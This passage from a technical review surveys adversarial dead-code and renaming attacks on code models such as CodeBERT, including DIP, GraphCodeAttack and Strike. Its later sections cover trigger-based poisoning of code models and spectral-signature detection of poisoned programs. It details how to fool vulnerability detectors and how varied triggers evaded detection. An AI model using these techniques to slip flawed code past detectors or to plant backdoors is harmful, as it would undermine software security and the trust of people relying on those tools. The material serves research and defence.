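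Srikant and colleagues make the problem continuous by letting each zᵢ, and each entry of each uᵢ, take any value between 0 and 1. A site can then be 60% selected and hold a mixture of words. No real program looks like this, but the loss now has gradients with respect to z and u, which the attacker can use to improve both step by step.

A gradient step may break the constraints, so the attacker follows each step with a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies them. Suppose three sites have the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) after a step and the budget is one. Their sum is 1.8, which exceeds the budget. The projection subtracts the same amount from every value and sets any negative result to zero. Subtracting 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which sums to one. A simple numerical search finds the amount to subtract. At the end, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and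 draws a set of sites and words from them.

Updating z and u together tended to get stuck in poor solutions. With five sites, Srikant and colleagues got better results by alternating between improving the choice of sites with the words fixed and improving the words with the sites fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation, but alternating needed only three rounds, compared with about ten for the joint method.

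They also found that the loss was jagged, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss nearby. To smooth it, they averaged the loss over ten copies of u, each shifted slightly at random. In one of their examples, the model correctly predicted the name "call" for a Python method. Renaming a variable at a random site, from `key` to `save`, didn't change the prediction. Choosing the site by optimisation, which renamed a parameter from `a` to `copies`, didn't change it either. With smoothing, the attack chose the same parameter but renamed it `datetime`, and the model predicted "create".

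### The gain from choosing the site

Srikant and colleagues tested their attack on a model that reads a function as a sequence of tokens and predicts its name word by word. They used about 2,800 Python functions and 2,300 Java functions whose names the model had predicted entirely correctly. Their attack success rate is the percentage of correctly predicted words that the attack makes wrong, so changing one word of a two-word name counts as half a success. The earlier attack in the table is by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The last two columns give results for the alternating method.

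| Language and budget | Earlier attack, random sites | Optimised sites | Optimised sites with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 1 site | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Python, 5 sites | 37.50 | 43.53 | 51.68 |
| Java, 1 site | 22.93 | 25.95 | 29.08 |
| Java, 5 sites | 33.16 | 33.41 | 40.53 |

The improvement of about one and a half times that Srikant and colleagues describe is accurate for Python with one site, where the success rate rose by 52%, but this is the largest of the four gains. With five sites in Java, the rate rose by 22%. Much of the gain comes from smoothing. For Python with one site, choosing the site added 3.29 percentage points and smoothing added a further 7.09. For Java with five sites, choosing the sites added only 0.25 points, perhaps because an attacker who can change five sites will often hit some good ones by chance.

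Attacks succeeded more often with more sites, but each additional site helped less. The best attack on Python succeeded about 50% of the time with five sites and about 60% with 20.

Choosing both the sites and the words at random had a success rate of 0.00% in both languages. For code2vec, by contrast, random names in an unused declaration flipped 45% of predictions. The two experiments used different models and measures, and Yefet and colleagues gave their random baseline several tries. Even so, it is surprising that thousands of random edits did not change a single word of the model's output. The 0.00% figure is too weak a basis for concluding that random insertions are generally harmless.

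The results also don't show how well dead code works by itself. The optimiser could choose from six kinds of change. Four rename or replace something, and the other two insert a print statement or a block of dead code. When Srikant and colleagues left out the print statement, the success rate for Python fell from 30.25% to 26.46% with one site, but barely changed with five (51.68% against 51.24%). They do not report a separate result for the dead-code block. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) later tested programs made with this method on much larger models.

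### What stays the same from program to program

Both attacks adapt the inserted words to each program, but neither changes the form of the inserted statement. DAMP always adds a declaration with one free name. Yefet and colleagues always put it at the end of the method in their experiments, although some of their printed examples have it at the start. Srikant and colleagues let the position vary, but they write the possible statements in advance, and their dead-code block has only one slot, in the condition of its guard.

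This follows from the use of gradients, because a one-hot vector can represent a choice between words in an existing slot but has no entry that would turn a declaration into a loop. Yefet and colleagues note that swapping statements or operators isn't differentiable either. Srikant and colleagues can switch between kinds of change only because someone gives each kind its own sites in the list of positions before the optimisation starts.

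Every declaration that DAMP inserts has the same form, so it adds the same small piece of syntax tree, with a type and a name as its leaves. A model like code2vec therefore receives the same path between these two leaves in every attacked program, and only the name changes.

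## Choosing the inserted code without the model's gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to work by trial and error. This takes many queries, but the attacker doesn't have to fill a slot in one fixed kind of statement. The insertion can be an empty loop, a line copied from another program or a few lines written by a language model. Four published attacks take advantage of this, ranging from CARROT, which varies the inserted code least, to a 2026 attack that has no template.

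### CARROT: hand-written templates

CARROT, which Zhang, Fu and colleagues published in 2022, either renames variables or inserts dead code from a list of templates written in advance. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) mentions `if (false)` and `while (false)` among the templates. CARROT can also wrap part of the original program in a redundant branch, where the code still runs and only the added condition is superfluous. The template text is fixed, and the search decides only which templates to insert, where and how many.

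The search is a form of hill climbing. Suppose the victim gives the correct label a probability of 90%. The attacker tries several insertions, finds one that lowers the probability to 75%, keeps it and looks for another that lowers it further. The attack succeeds when a different label becomes the most probable, and it fails if no remaining candidate lowers the correct label's probability before then. One version of CARROT uses the victim's gradients to choose candidates, and another proposes them at random. A black-box attacker can use only the random version.

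Hill climbing can get stuck because it misses changes that help only in combination. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, give the example of a bubble sort that CodeBERT correctly labelled "sort" with 96.52% probability. Neither CARROT nor ALERT, an attack that only renames variables, could change this prediction. But replacing the two `for` loops with `while` loops and renaming two parameters made CodeBERT label the program "palindrome" with 90.88% probability.

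Tian and colleagues also object that CARROT's dead code may badly damage a program's naturalness, especially in large amounts. This seems right for fixed templates, since one `if (false)` could be left over from debugging, but five in a short function would look suspicious. Tian and colleagues' own attack, CODA, uses rewriting and renaming instead of dead code. Across 15 victims, it revealed 88.05% more errors than CARROT.

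Dead code may not be CARROT's most effective technique. Nguyen and colleagues compared their own attack with a black-box version of CARROT that used random renaming, which they describe as CARROT's top performer against Transformers. Their figures for CARROT therefore don't measure the effect of its dead code.

### DIP: a line copied from another program

DIP keeps a single template, the unused string variable, and fills it with a line from another program. Trying every line of every available program at every position would take far too many queries, so Na and colleagues use a local copy of CodeBERT to decide what to try first. This step requires no access to the victim because the copy is the general pre-trained model, not one fine-tuned for the victim's task.

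The first step is to rank the positions. CodeBERT condenses a program into a single vector, r. Na and colleagues insert a block of ten unknown tokens at position p and compute the vector again, which gives r′. (They chose ten because the average statement in their test data has 9.7 tokens.) The score of the position is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

Vₚ = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

The score is 1 if the block leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, and it falls as the block turns the vector further. If the score is 0.99 with the block after the first statement and 0.93 with it after the second, DIP tries the second position first. The unknown tokens stand in for code that the attacker hasn't chosen yet, so the score measures how sensitive CodeBERT is to an insertion at that point.

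Next, DIP draws 30 programs at random from outside the victim's training and test data. It sorts them by how similar their vectors are to that of the program under attack, least similar first.

DIP then uses CodeBERT's attention scores to choose one line from each of these programs. An attention score measures how heavily the model draws on a token when it computes its representation of the code. DIP gives each line the score of its highest-scoring token and copies the line with the highest score. Na and colleagues take the scores from the second-to-last layer because they expect it to be less specialised for CodeBERT's training tasks than the last layer.

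The search starts at the most sensitive position and tries the 30 lines there one by one. If none works, it moves to the next position. A function with ten positions therefore allows up to 300 tries. DIP only checks whether the predicted label is wrong, so it would work against a classifier that returns only labels, without confidence scores.

In one of Na and colleagues' examples, a Java method writes an image to a file, and its most frequent variable is `out`. DIP adds a string called `out_2` containing a line of code that opens a web address for reading. ALERT instead renames `out` to `url`, but it also changes `System.out` to the nonexistent `System.url`, so the method won't compile.

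### How well DIP works

Na and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of three tasks, producing nine victim models. The tests used 1,000 pairs of Java methods for clone detection, 1,000 C functions for defect detection and 132 Python programs for authorship. They compared DIP with ALERT, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for new variable names, and with MHM, an older renaming attack based on random sampling. The table gives attack success rates as percentages and the average number of queries that DIP needed.

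| Task | Victim | MHM | ALERT | DIP | DIP's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.2 | 28.6 | 46.7 | 19.9 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 4.2 | 9.2 | 36.6 | 78.2 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 4.6 | 22.0 | 31.8 | 38.2 |
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 27.4 | 31.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 41.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 71.0 |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 49.3 | 46.9 | 49.7 | 61.0 |
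| Authorship | CodeBERT | 15.9 | 29.6 | 31.1 | 300.2 |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 26.5 | 50.8 | 61.4 | 292.6 |
| Authorship | CodeT5 | 36.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| Average | | 25.1 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 106.2 |

DIP had the highest success rate against each of the nine victims, but most of its lead came from clone detection. Against CodeT5 on defect detection, it beat MHM by only 0.4 percentage points. Against CodeBERT on authorship, it beat ALERT by 1.5 points, or about two of the 132 programs.

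The difference in queries is larger. DIP needed 106.2 on average, compared with 440.1 for ALERT and 537.7 for MHM. These averages include only successful attacks. DIP failed more often than it succeeded, and each failure on a function with ten positions used 300 queries that the average leaves out. The averages for ALERT and MHM also exclude failures, so DIP probably does need fewer queries, but an attacker who can't tell in advance which attacks will fail should expect to use many more than 106 per program. DIP's advantage in running time is smaller because the preparation with CodeBERT takes time. Na and colleagues report that DIP took about half as long as ALERT and a third as long as MHM.

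Some of the successful insertions also worked on other models. Of the examples that fooled CodeBERT on clone detection, 31.3% also fooled GraphCodeBERT and 22.0% fooled CodeT5. Examples made for GraphCodeBERT transferred less well, and only 12.6% fooled CodeBERT. An attacker could therefore search for insertions using their own model and try them on the target model, though most would fail.

### What the ranking contributes

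Na and colleagues tested each step by replacing it with a random choice, using CodeBERT and clone detection.

| Version of DIP | Success rate (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.7 | 19.9 |
| Programs not ranked by dissimilarity | 45.2 | 26.0 |
| Positions in random order | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Lines picked at random | 47.0 | 110.3 |

The DIP paper states that every reduced version had a lower success rate, but in its table the rate was the same with random positions and slightly higher with random lines. The result for positions is expected, because DIP tries every position if it has to, so a better order only helps it find a working insertion sooner. The attention scores cut the number of queries to less than a fifth, but lines chosen without them were just as likely to work eventually.

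DIP's success must therefore come mainly from trying many different pieces of code in many places. Further tests show that the pieces need to look like code. Ten consecutive tokens from another program succeeded in 42.7% of cases, ten tokens picked separately from across the program in 21.1%, and five separate tokens in 11.9%. A short English text about wanting to fool the model succeeded in 0.1%. Na and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to handle English in strings because it is common there. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since they tried only one English text but drew code from 30 programs for each attack. Still, if an unused string variable were enough to confuse the victim, the English text should have worked more often.

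So the quoted line does most of the work, and it changes from program to program, while the wrapper around it stays the same.

### GraphCodeAttack: mined syntax-tree patterns

Nguyen and colleagues vary the structure of the inserted code as well as its wording. Their attack, GraphCodeAttack, searches for syntax-tree fragments that tend to occur in programs with one predicted label but not in those with another. It inserts a fragment that the target program lacks, then uses a language model to turn the fragment into code.

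To find the fragments, Nguyen and colleagues run the victim on a large collection of programs and record its predictions. The true labels don't matter, because the aim is to learn what the victim associates with each label. For two labels, 0 and 1, a mining algorithm called gSpan-CORK gives a fragment the score

q = −(a₀ × a₁ + p₀ × p₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are the numbers of programs with each label in which the fragment is absent, and p₀ and p₁ are the numbers in which it is present. The products count the pairs of programs with different labels that the fragment can't tell apart. Suppose there are ten programs with each label. A fragment that occurs in five of each scores −(5 × 5 + 5 × 5) = −50, whereas a fragment that occurs in eight programs with label 0 and one with label 1 scores −(2 × 9 + 8 × 1) = −26. The best possible score is 0, for a fragment that occurs in all the programs with one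 label and none with the other. The algorithm looks for a set of fragments with the highest total score. With more than two labels, it compares each label with all the others together.

A fragment found in this way has gaps. It may include an `if` statement without its condition, or a binary operation without its operator, such as `+` or `<`. Nguyen and colleagues write the fragment out as text and leave blanks for the missing parts.

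To attack a program, Nguyen and colleagues first delete each statement in turn and measure how much the victim model's confidence falls. They insert the new code next to the statement whose deletion lowers confidence most. In one Python example, that statement is `f = sys.stdin`, which gives the program access to its input. They choose the fragment to insert using a decision tree trained to predict the victim's label from the fragments a program contains. For each fragment the program lacks, the tree estimates how likely adding it is to change the prediction. A version of CodeBERT trained on the relevant programming language then fills in the fragment's blanks using the surrounding code. If the prediction doesn't change, the attack inserts another fragment, continuing until it succeeds or runs out of queries or time.

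### How GraphCodeAttack keeps the new code from running

If the fragment has a condition, GraphCodeAttack changes it to `false && (…)`, with the language model's text in the brackets. C and Java evaluate the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true, so the program never evaluates that text. GraphCodeAttack puts fragments without a condition inside a dead block. Only the guard stays constant across insertions, so the code behind it can vary.

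This works for `if` statements and `while` loops, but a C or Java `for` loop is riskier because it runs its first part once before checking the condition. If the language model writes `for (i = 0; false && (…); i++)` and the program already uses `i`, the insertion sets `i` to zero even though the loop body never runs.

Nguyen and colleagues check the new code with a parser and retry up to five times if it finds an error. A parser can detect a missing bracket, but it misses undeclared variables in Java and assignments to global names in Python, which can break a program even when they are in a block that never runs. The guard is a good reason to think most of these insertions are harmless, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't compile or run the altered programs to check.

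### Results for GraphCodeAttack

Nguyen and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on the same three kinds of task that Na and colleagues used. The vulnerability data consists of 27,318 functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, two open-source C projects. The authorship data comes from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, with ten Python files by each of 66 entrants. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries, and GraphCodeAttack also had a 100-second limit. The table gives success rates in per cent.

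| Task | Victim | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT (random renaming) | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 61.2 | 48.5 | 33.7 |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 84.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 77.4 | 62.0 | 53.6 |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 79.9 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 40.1 | 10.8 | 27.3 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 5.3 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

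On average, GraphCodeAttack succeeded in 58.0% of cases, compared with 44.3% for CARROT and 43.5% for ALERT. Nguyen and colleagues report these differences as relative improvements of about 30% and 33%, which correspond to about 14 and 15 percentage points. For clone detection on GraphCodeBERT, their attack succeeded in only 5.3% of cases, about half the rate of random renaming, although they call the result comparable.

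GraphCodeBERT was no more robust than CodeBERT on the other two tasks, even though it receives a data-flow graph. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the graph includes dead branches. If the language model fills a blank with a variable from the surrounding program, the inserted code adds edges to the graph just as executable code would.

The attack needs more queries than the limit of 2,000 suggests. Nguyen and colleagues mined their fragments from the victim's training programs, without the labels. For vulnerability detection there are 21,854 such programs, and the attacker needs the victim's prediction for each one. The attacker only has to collect these predictions once per victim, so they add few queries per program for someone who attacks thousands of programs. For someone who wants to get one function past a vulnerability detector, they account for by far the most queries, and that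 attacker would also need suitable programs to start with.

The insertions are also long. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack added an average of 56 tokens, lengthening functions by an average of 57%. Renaming with ALERT changed about 13% of the tokens. The Python programs in the authorship task are much longer, so an average of 90 added tokens lengthened them by only 14%.

The inserted code was less varied than the method allows. One control-flow fragment appeared in 98.7% of successful attacks on CodeBERT's authorship classifier. In the vulnerability task, two fragments appeared in 86.4% and 80.7% of successful attacks. These figures don't include the guard. The language model changes the words in the blanks, but a defender would often find the same piece of syntax tree behind the same kind of condition.

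### Strike: lines written by a language model

Strike, an attack that Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model instead of a template to write the inserted code. A parser first divides the program into its innermost blocks, such as a declaration or a loop. Strike then sends each block to the language model and asks it to insert one to four lines that have no effect.

The prompt calls for lines that look like a developer's temporary checks or inspections of local variables. They must not read input or write output, call other methods, change existing variables, throw exceptions or alter control flow. For example, `boolean unchanged = best == values[0];` could meet these conditions in the `largest` method from the earlier section. It reads two existing values and stores a result that nothing uses. Unlike a block behind a false guard, this line runs, so its safety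 depends on what it does.

One request produces ten versions of a block. Strike discards duplicates and versions that don't parse, then uses CodeBERT to compare the rest with the original block and keeps the five most similar. DIP instead looks for lines from programs unlike the one it attacks.

Strike queries the victim only after this filtering. It starts by testing three candidates and keeps the one that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct label. It then builds on that candidate by changing other blocks. After two rounds without improvement, the search tests two candidates at a time instead of three, and eventually stops.

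If the dead code doesn't change the prediction, Strike then rewrites control structures, reorders independent statements and finally renames variables and functions. In one pair of Java methods, the inserted lines alone fooled the victim model after 152 queries, while four other attacks failed after 674 to 2,783 queries. In most cases, though, the later stages matter too.

### How much of Strike's success comes from dead code

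On vulnerability detection, the complete attack was about as successful against CodeGPT (98.82%) and CodeT5 (97.91%) as against CodeBERT. It made CodeBERT classify 99.23% of the vulnerable functions as benign and 98.50% of the benign ones as vulnerable. On clone detection, its success rates were much lower, at 41.98% against CodeBERT and 32.45% against CodeGPT.

Duan and colleagues also attacked models that write one-sentence summaries of code. They counted a success when the altered program's summary no longer shared any sequence of four words with the reference summary. Strike succeeded on 89.98% of programs with CodeBERT and 66.31% with CodeGPT. A summary can lose all its four-word matches and still be correct, so a success here is not necessarily an error by the model, as a wrong label would be.

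Duan and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes by removing it and running the attack again. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95 | 65.86 | 64.74 |
| Without dead code | 67.04 | 61.38 | 58.15 |
| Renaming only | 63.04 | 53.23 | 48.38 |
| Without renaming | 28.89 | 29.31 | 37.52 |

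Dead code adds between 4.5 and 9.9 percentage points to the success rate of the other changes, and renaming adds far more. There is no result for dead code alone, but the last row gives an approximate upper limit. Without renaming, Strike first inserts dead code, stops if that works and otherwise tries the two other structural changes. Dead code alone is therefore very unlikely to have succeeded more often than the 28.89% that all three achieved together against CodeBERT. The near-perfect rates on vulnerability detection are for the whole sequence of changes.

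Duan and colleagues normally used OpenChat-3.5, a small open language model released in 2023. Replacing it with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano left the results for CodeBERT almost unchanged. On vulnerability detection with CodeGPT, it reduced the success rate from 98.82% to 91.54%, but also cut the average number of queries from 1,409 to 332.

Newer victim models were no safer. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code model from 2024, Strike changed 99.96% of the correct predictions, using 806 queries on average. But this model had classified only about 62% of the functions correctly before the attack, so it was no better at the task than the older ones.

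### Checking that the written lines are harmless

A language model may not follow its instructions, so Duan and colleagues checked the altered programs before counting an attack as successful. For dead code, the check requires that all the original statements are unchanged and that the new ones don't assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere in the program. The check passed 98.72% of the insertions, failed 0.61% and was inconclusive for the other 0.67%.

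An inserted line can follow these rules and still introduce a bug. For example, `int next = values[i + 1];` changes no existing variable and calls no function, but it may read past the end of the array on the last pass through a loop. This raises an exception in Java, and in C it is the kind of memory error that a vulnerability detector should find. If such a line makes a benign function vulnerable, a detector that changes its prediction to "vulnerable" is correct, so the attack has not caused a misclassification.

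Running the programs would reveal some of these errors. Duan and colleagues did this for vulnerability detection, using functions from Juliet, a collection of small C programs written to test bug-finding tools. They put each altered function back into its original file, compiled and ran it, and compared the result with the unaltered version's. To pass, a vulnerable program had to produce the same category of error as before, and a benign one had to finish normally with the same output. They could test about 88% of the functions this way, and 98.39% to 98.78% of the altered versions passed. Counting only attacks that passed lowered the success rate against CodeBERT on the tested functions from 98.82% to 97.57%.

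This would be the best evidence of preserved behaviour for any of the four attacks, but it is unclear which programs the execution results describe. Duan and colleagues report training on 21,854 functions from Juliet, with 2,732 each for validation and testing, and a CodeBERT accuracy of 63.76%. Nguyen and colleagues report the same split and accuracy for functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and Duan and colleagues have not explained it. If the attacked functions came from FFmpeg and QEMU, nobody could have put them back into Juliet files and run them.

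### Comparing the attacks

DIP, GraphCodeAttack and Strike have all been tested on CodeBERT, so those results are the closest to a common test. Success rates are in per cent. CARROT is missing because Nguyen and colleagues used only its renaming in their comparison.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Authorship | What the query figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 46.7 | 44.6 | 31.1 | average over successes only |
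| GraphCodeAttack | 40.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | limit of 2,000 per program, plus mining |
| Strike, all stages | 42.0 | 98.9 | not tested | average over all attacked programs |

The figures for vulnerability detection exaggerate the difference between DIP and the others. Na and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both tested ALERT against CodeBERT on the same dataset, but it succeeded on 31.4% of functions in the first experiment and 53.6% in the second, probably because they calculated the success rate differently. The formula that Na and colleagues give, read literally, divides the number of successes by all test inputs, including those that the victim had already got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues evidently divide by the correctly classified inputs, as most researchers do. CodeBERT got only 63.3% of the functions right in Na and colleagues' experiment, so even a perfect attack would score 63.3%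 on their measure. Dividing by that accuracy raises ALERT's figure to 49.6%, which is close to Nguyen and colleagues' result, and DIP's to about 70%.

On clone detection, the victim models were right about 97% of the time, so the choice of denominator makes little difference. DIP's one quoted line did at least as well as the more elaborate attacks, including one that could also rename every variable. This may be because a clone detector judges whether two programs do the same job, and DIP takes its lines from programs unlike the one it attacks. Strike favours versions that resemble the original, which may make it less effective on this task. But the three experiments used different test samples and separately trained victims, so a difference of a few percentage points doesn't establish which attack is better.

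Query counts are even less comparable. DIP's average of 19.9 for clone detection excludes failed attacks, while Strike's average of 906 includes them, along with the queries used for renaming. Strike also makes about four or five requests per program to its own language model. These don't reach the victim, so they add to the attacker's costs but not to the risk that the victim's operator notices the attack.

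Each group also measures naturalness differently. Na and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which scores how closely two programs match in their tokens, syntax trees and data flow. DIP scored 0.88 and ALERT 0.76, but this comparison favours any attack that leaves the original code in place, because renaming a variable everywhere lowers the score even if the new name is sensible, while adding one strange line barely changes it. Na and colleagues also treat a high score as evidence that the program still does the same thing. It isn't, because a single added line that crashed the program would lower the score just as little.

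Duan and colleagues report an average similarity of 96.89% between the original and altered programs for vulnerability detection with CodeBERT. They calculate it from CodeBERT's representations, which Strike also uses to choose its candidates, so a high value is partly a result of that choice. Their better evidence comes from 12 experienced programmers who rated 330 pairs of programs, giving Strike high ratings for naturalness and CODA lower ones. But the raters saw the finished examples, which could also contain rewritten loops and new names, so the ratings don't apply to the inserted lines alone. Neither the similarity score nor the ratings measure how predictable the inserted code is to a language model trained on ordinary programs.

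The more an insertion varies, the harder it is to show that it is harmless. Each CARROT template needs to be checked only once per programming language. DIP's string declaration is nearly as easy to check, although Na and colleagues report no compilation test. GraphCodeAttack can insert almost anything because its guard keeps the code from running, except in cases such as the `for` loop. Strike has no guard, so every new line needs its own check.

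A guard or wrapper that makes an insertion easy to verify also gives a defender something to look for. Strike removes that clue, but its inserted lines may still resemble one another. They all come from the same prompt, and a language model writing temporary checks for thousands of programs may well use similar names and comparisons. Duan and colleagues don't measure this similarity.

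## How a repeated template becomes something a model recognises

The models in the attacks described so far had never been trained on altered programs. code2vec had learned from ordinary methods that the word `upperhexdigits` goes with certain names, but its training data included no methods in which the word had been added as a decoy. An attacker could therefore reuse the same guard or wrapper any number of times without the model learning to recognise it. A model can learn to recognise a template only if its training data contain that template, and the labels on those examples determine how it learns to respond.

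### Ignore, obey or flag

Suppose half the programs used to train a vulnerability detector are vulnerable, and someone adds the same `if (false)` block to 1% of them.

If the altered programs keep their correct labels and come equally from both classes, half of the programs with the block are vulnerable, the same share as among programs without it. The block then doesn't help predict the label, so the model makes fewer training errors if it ignores the block. Adversarial training relies on this. But if a defender adds the block only to vulnerable programs, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of vulnerability, even though every label is correct.

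A poisoner deliberately ties the inserted block to one label. If every training program with the block is labelled "benign", the block predicts that label perfectly, which nothing else in the code does, so the model learns to classify programs with the block as benign.

A defender can also give the altered programs their own label, "altered", or train a separate model only to distinguish altered programs from unaltered ones. The inserted block is then perfect evidence of tampering, and the model learns to flag it.

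An inserted template is easy for a model to learn only if it always goes with the same label. In *TrojanedCM*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023) present a public collection of deliberately poisoned code models. To poison a vulnerability detector, they insert a line such as `assert(-15<=0);`, picked at random from a short list, into vulnerable functions and relabel them as benign. They also tried inserting such lines into functions of both classes and reversing each label, but this produced "drastically lower attack success rates". The line no longer indicates a single label, so the model has to predict the correct label and then reverse it, and CodeBERT is often wrong on this dataset to begin with.

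For clone detection, Hussain and colleagues had more success when they always put the line in the first quarter of the second program than when they put it after a random line of either program. A constant position gives the model another pattern to learn.

### Counting the repetitions

In a hypothetical training set of 500,000 programs, 1% of which contain an insertion, a fixed template occurs 5,000 times. If the attacker instead draws evenly from 1,000 variants, each exact string occurs only about five times. But if the variants all share a skeleton, such as a comparison that is never true followed by a message, the skeleton still occurs 5,000 times.

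Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few examples. The skeleton comes with the same label every time, so its effects on the weights add up, while the effects of the original code partly cancel out because that code differs from one poisoned program to the next. A neural network can also learn from the parts that the strings share, which helps because it would learn little from five copies of each string if it had to memorise them whole.

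The shared part must be rare in unaltered programs. If the same skeleton also occurred in 45,000 clean programs, only one in ten programs containing it would have been altered, so it would be weak evidence of alteration.

### Poisoning with fixed and varied triggers

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested how much variation hinders a poisoner. Their two models predict a method's name from its body. One is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of tokens. The other, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree. The training sets contain about 490,000 Java methods and 408,000 Python functions.

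Their fixed trigger is the line `if random() < 0: print("fail")`. Their varied trigger is an `if` or `while` block whose condition is never true, drawn from the grammar in the earlier section. The number in the comparison has two decimal places, as does the function's argument if there is one. The message is either one of twelve words, such as "crash" or "delete", or a random four-letter string.

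Even without the random strings, the grammar can produce hundreds of millions of different blocks, so hardly any two poisoned programs contain the same one. But half of the blocks begin with `while`, a fifth call `random`, and all compare the result of one of five functions with a number.

Each poisoned program is a copy of a method in the training set, with the trigger inserted and the name changed to "create entry", a name Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi picked at random. The original stays in the training set with its correct name. Since the training set contains the same method with and without the trigger, only the trigger can account for the different name. For Java, a poisoning rate of 1% means about 4,900 such copies.

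At this rate, the LSTM trained on Java predicted "create entry" for 99.9% of test methods with the fixed trigger and 97.2% of those with the varied one. Nearly all the varied blocks in the test were new to the model, so it must have learned something they have in common. Without poisoning, its F1 score on clean methods was 36.4. With poisoning, it was 37.3 for the fixed trigger and 36.8 for the varied one, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

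Variation made little difference in most other settings too. For the LSTM trained on Python, the success rates at a 1% poisoning rate were 97.8% and 96.9%. For code2seq on Java, the varied trigger did slightly better, at 94.6% against 93.6%. The exception was code2seq on Python, where the varied trigger worked on 78.0% of functions and the fixed one on 97.9%. At 5% poisoning, this gap almost disappeared (98.5% against 98.8%), as one would expect if the model needed more examples to find the common skeleton.

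A more complicated target was a much bigger obstacle. In another version of the attack, the poisoned label was the method's correct name with "new" added to the front, so the model had to learn a rule instead of a single answer. Even at 10% poisoning, the attack worked on only 69.8% of Java methods with the fixed trigger and 67.9% with the varied one. On Python, the LSTM produced the intended name less than 19% of the time.

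### Finding poisoned programs with spectral signatures

A model that responds to a trigger must represent programs with the trigger differently from programs without it. A defender can look for this difference in the model's internal vectors. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed this method for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code.

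The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records a vector R(xᵢ) for each program xᵢ. The defender then subtracts the average vector, R̂, from each one, so that R(xᵢ) − R̂ describes how a program differs from the average. Finally, the defender finds the directions in which these centred vectors vary most, which are the top right singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.

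If the poisoned programs form a distinct group, one of these directions should run roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. If a share ε of the programs is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line that joins them. If D is large, this line becomes one of the main directions of variation.

Tran and colleagues use only the top direction. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use the top ten because a piece of code can affect the representation in more ways than a coloured pixel in a picture. The outlier score of a program is

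s(xᵢ) = ‖(R(xᵢ) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂

where the rows of V are the ten directions v₁, …, v₁₀. Multiplying by Vᵀ gives the program's projection onto each direction, and the score is the length of the resulting list of ten numbers. If the projections are 3 and 4 on two of the directions and 0 on the rest, the score is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The defender removes the highest-scoring programs, usually 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned ones, and trains a new model on the rest. This requires an estimate of the poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know.

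A lower poisoning rate makes the two groups harder to separate because the gap between their averages adds less variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the groups reliably if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where D is the gap, ε is the poisoning rate, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This requires a gap of about 11σ at 5% poisoning and about 24σ at 1%. The method can still work with a smaller gap, but the proof does not guarantee it.

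### When variation hides the trigger

For the LSTM, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi got their best results at low poisoning rates from the encoder output, a summary of the whole program that the network computes before it starts to predict the name. For code2seq, they had to use context vectors, the weighted mixtures of path representations from which the model predicts each word of the name. The table gives recall, the percentage of poisoned programs that the method removed.

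| Model | Language | Poisoning rate | Fixed trigger | Varied trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Java | 1% | 99.6 | 3.9 |
| LSTM | Java | 5% | 100 | 99.9 |
| LSTM | Python | 1% | 100 | 99.8 |
| LSTM | Python | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| code2seq | Java | 1% | 64.5 | 34.2 |
| code2seq | Java | 5% | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| code2seq | Python | 1% | 96.6 | 83.8 |
| code2seq | Python | 5% | 97.3 | 97.2 |

Varying the trigger hid it almost completely in the LSTM trained on Java at 1% poisoning. A new model trained after the removal step still responded to the varied trigger about 98% of the time, while the fixed trigger no longer worked at all. But the same grammar gave the trigger no protection on Python at 1%, or on Java at 5%.

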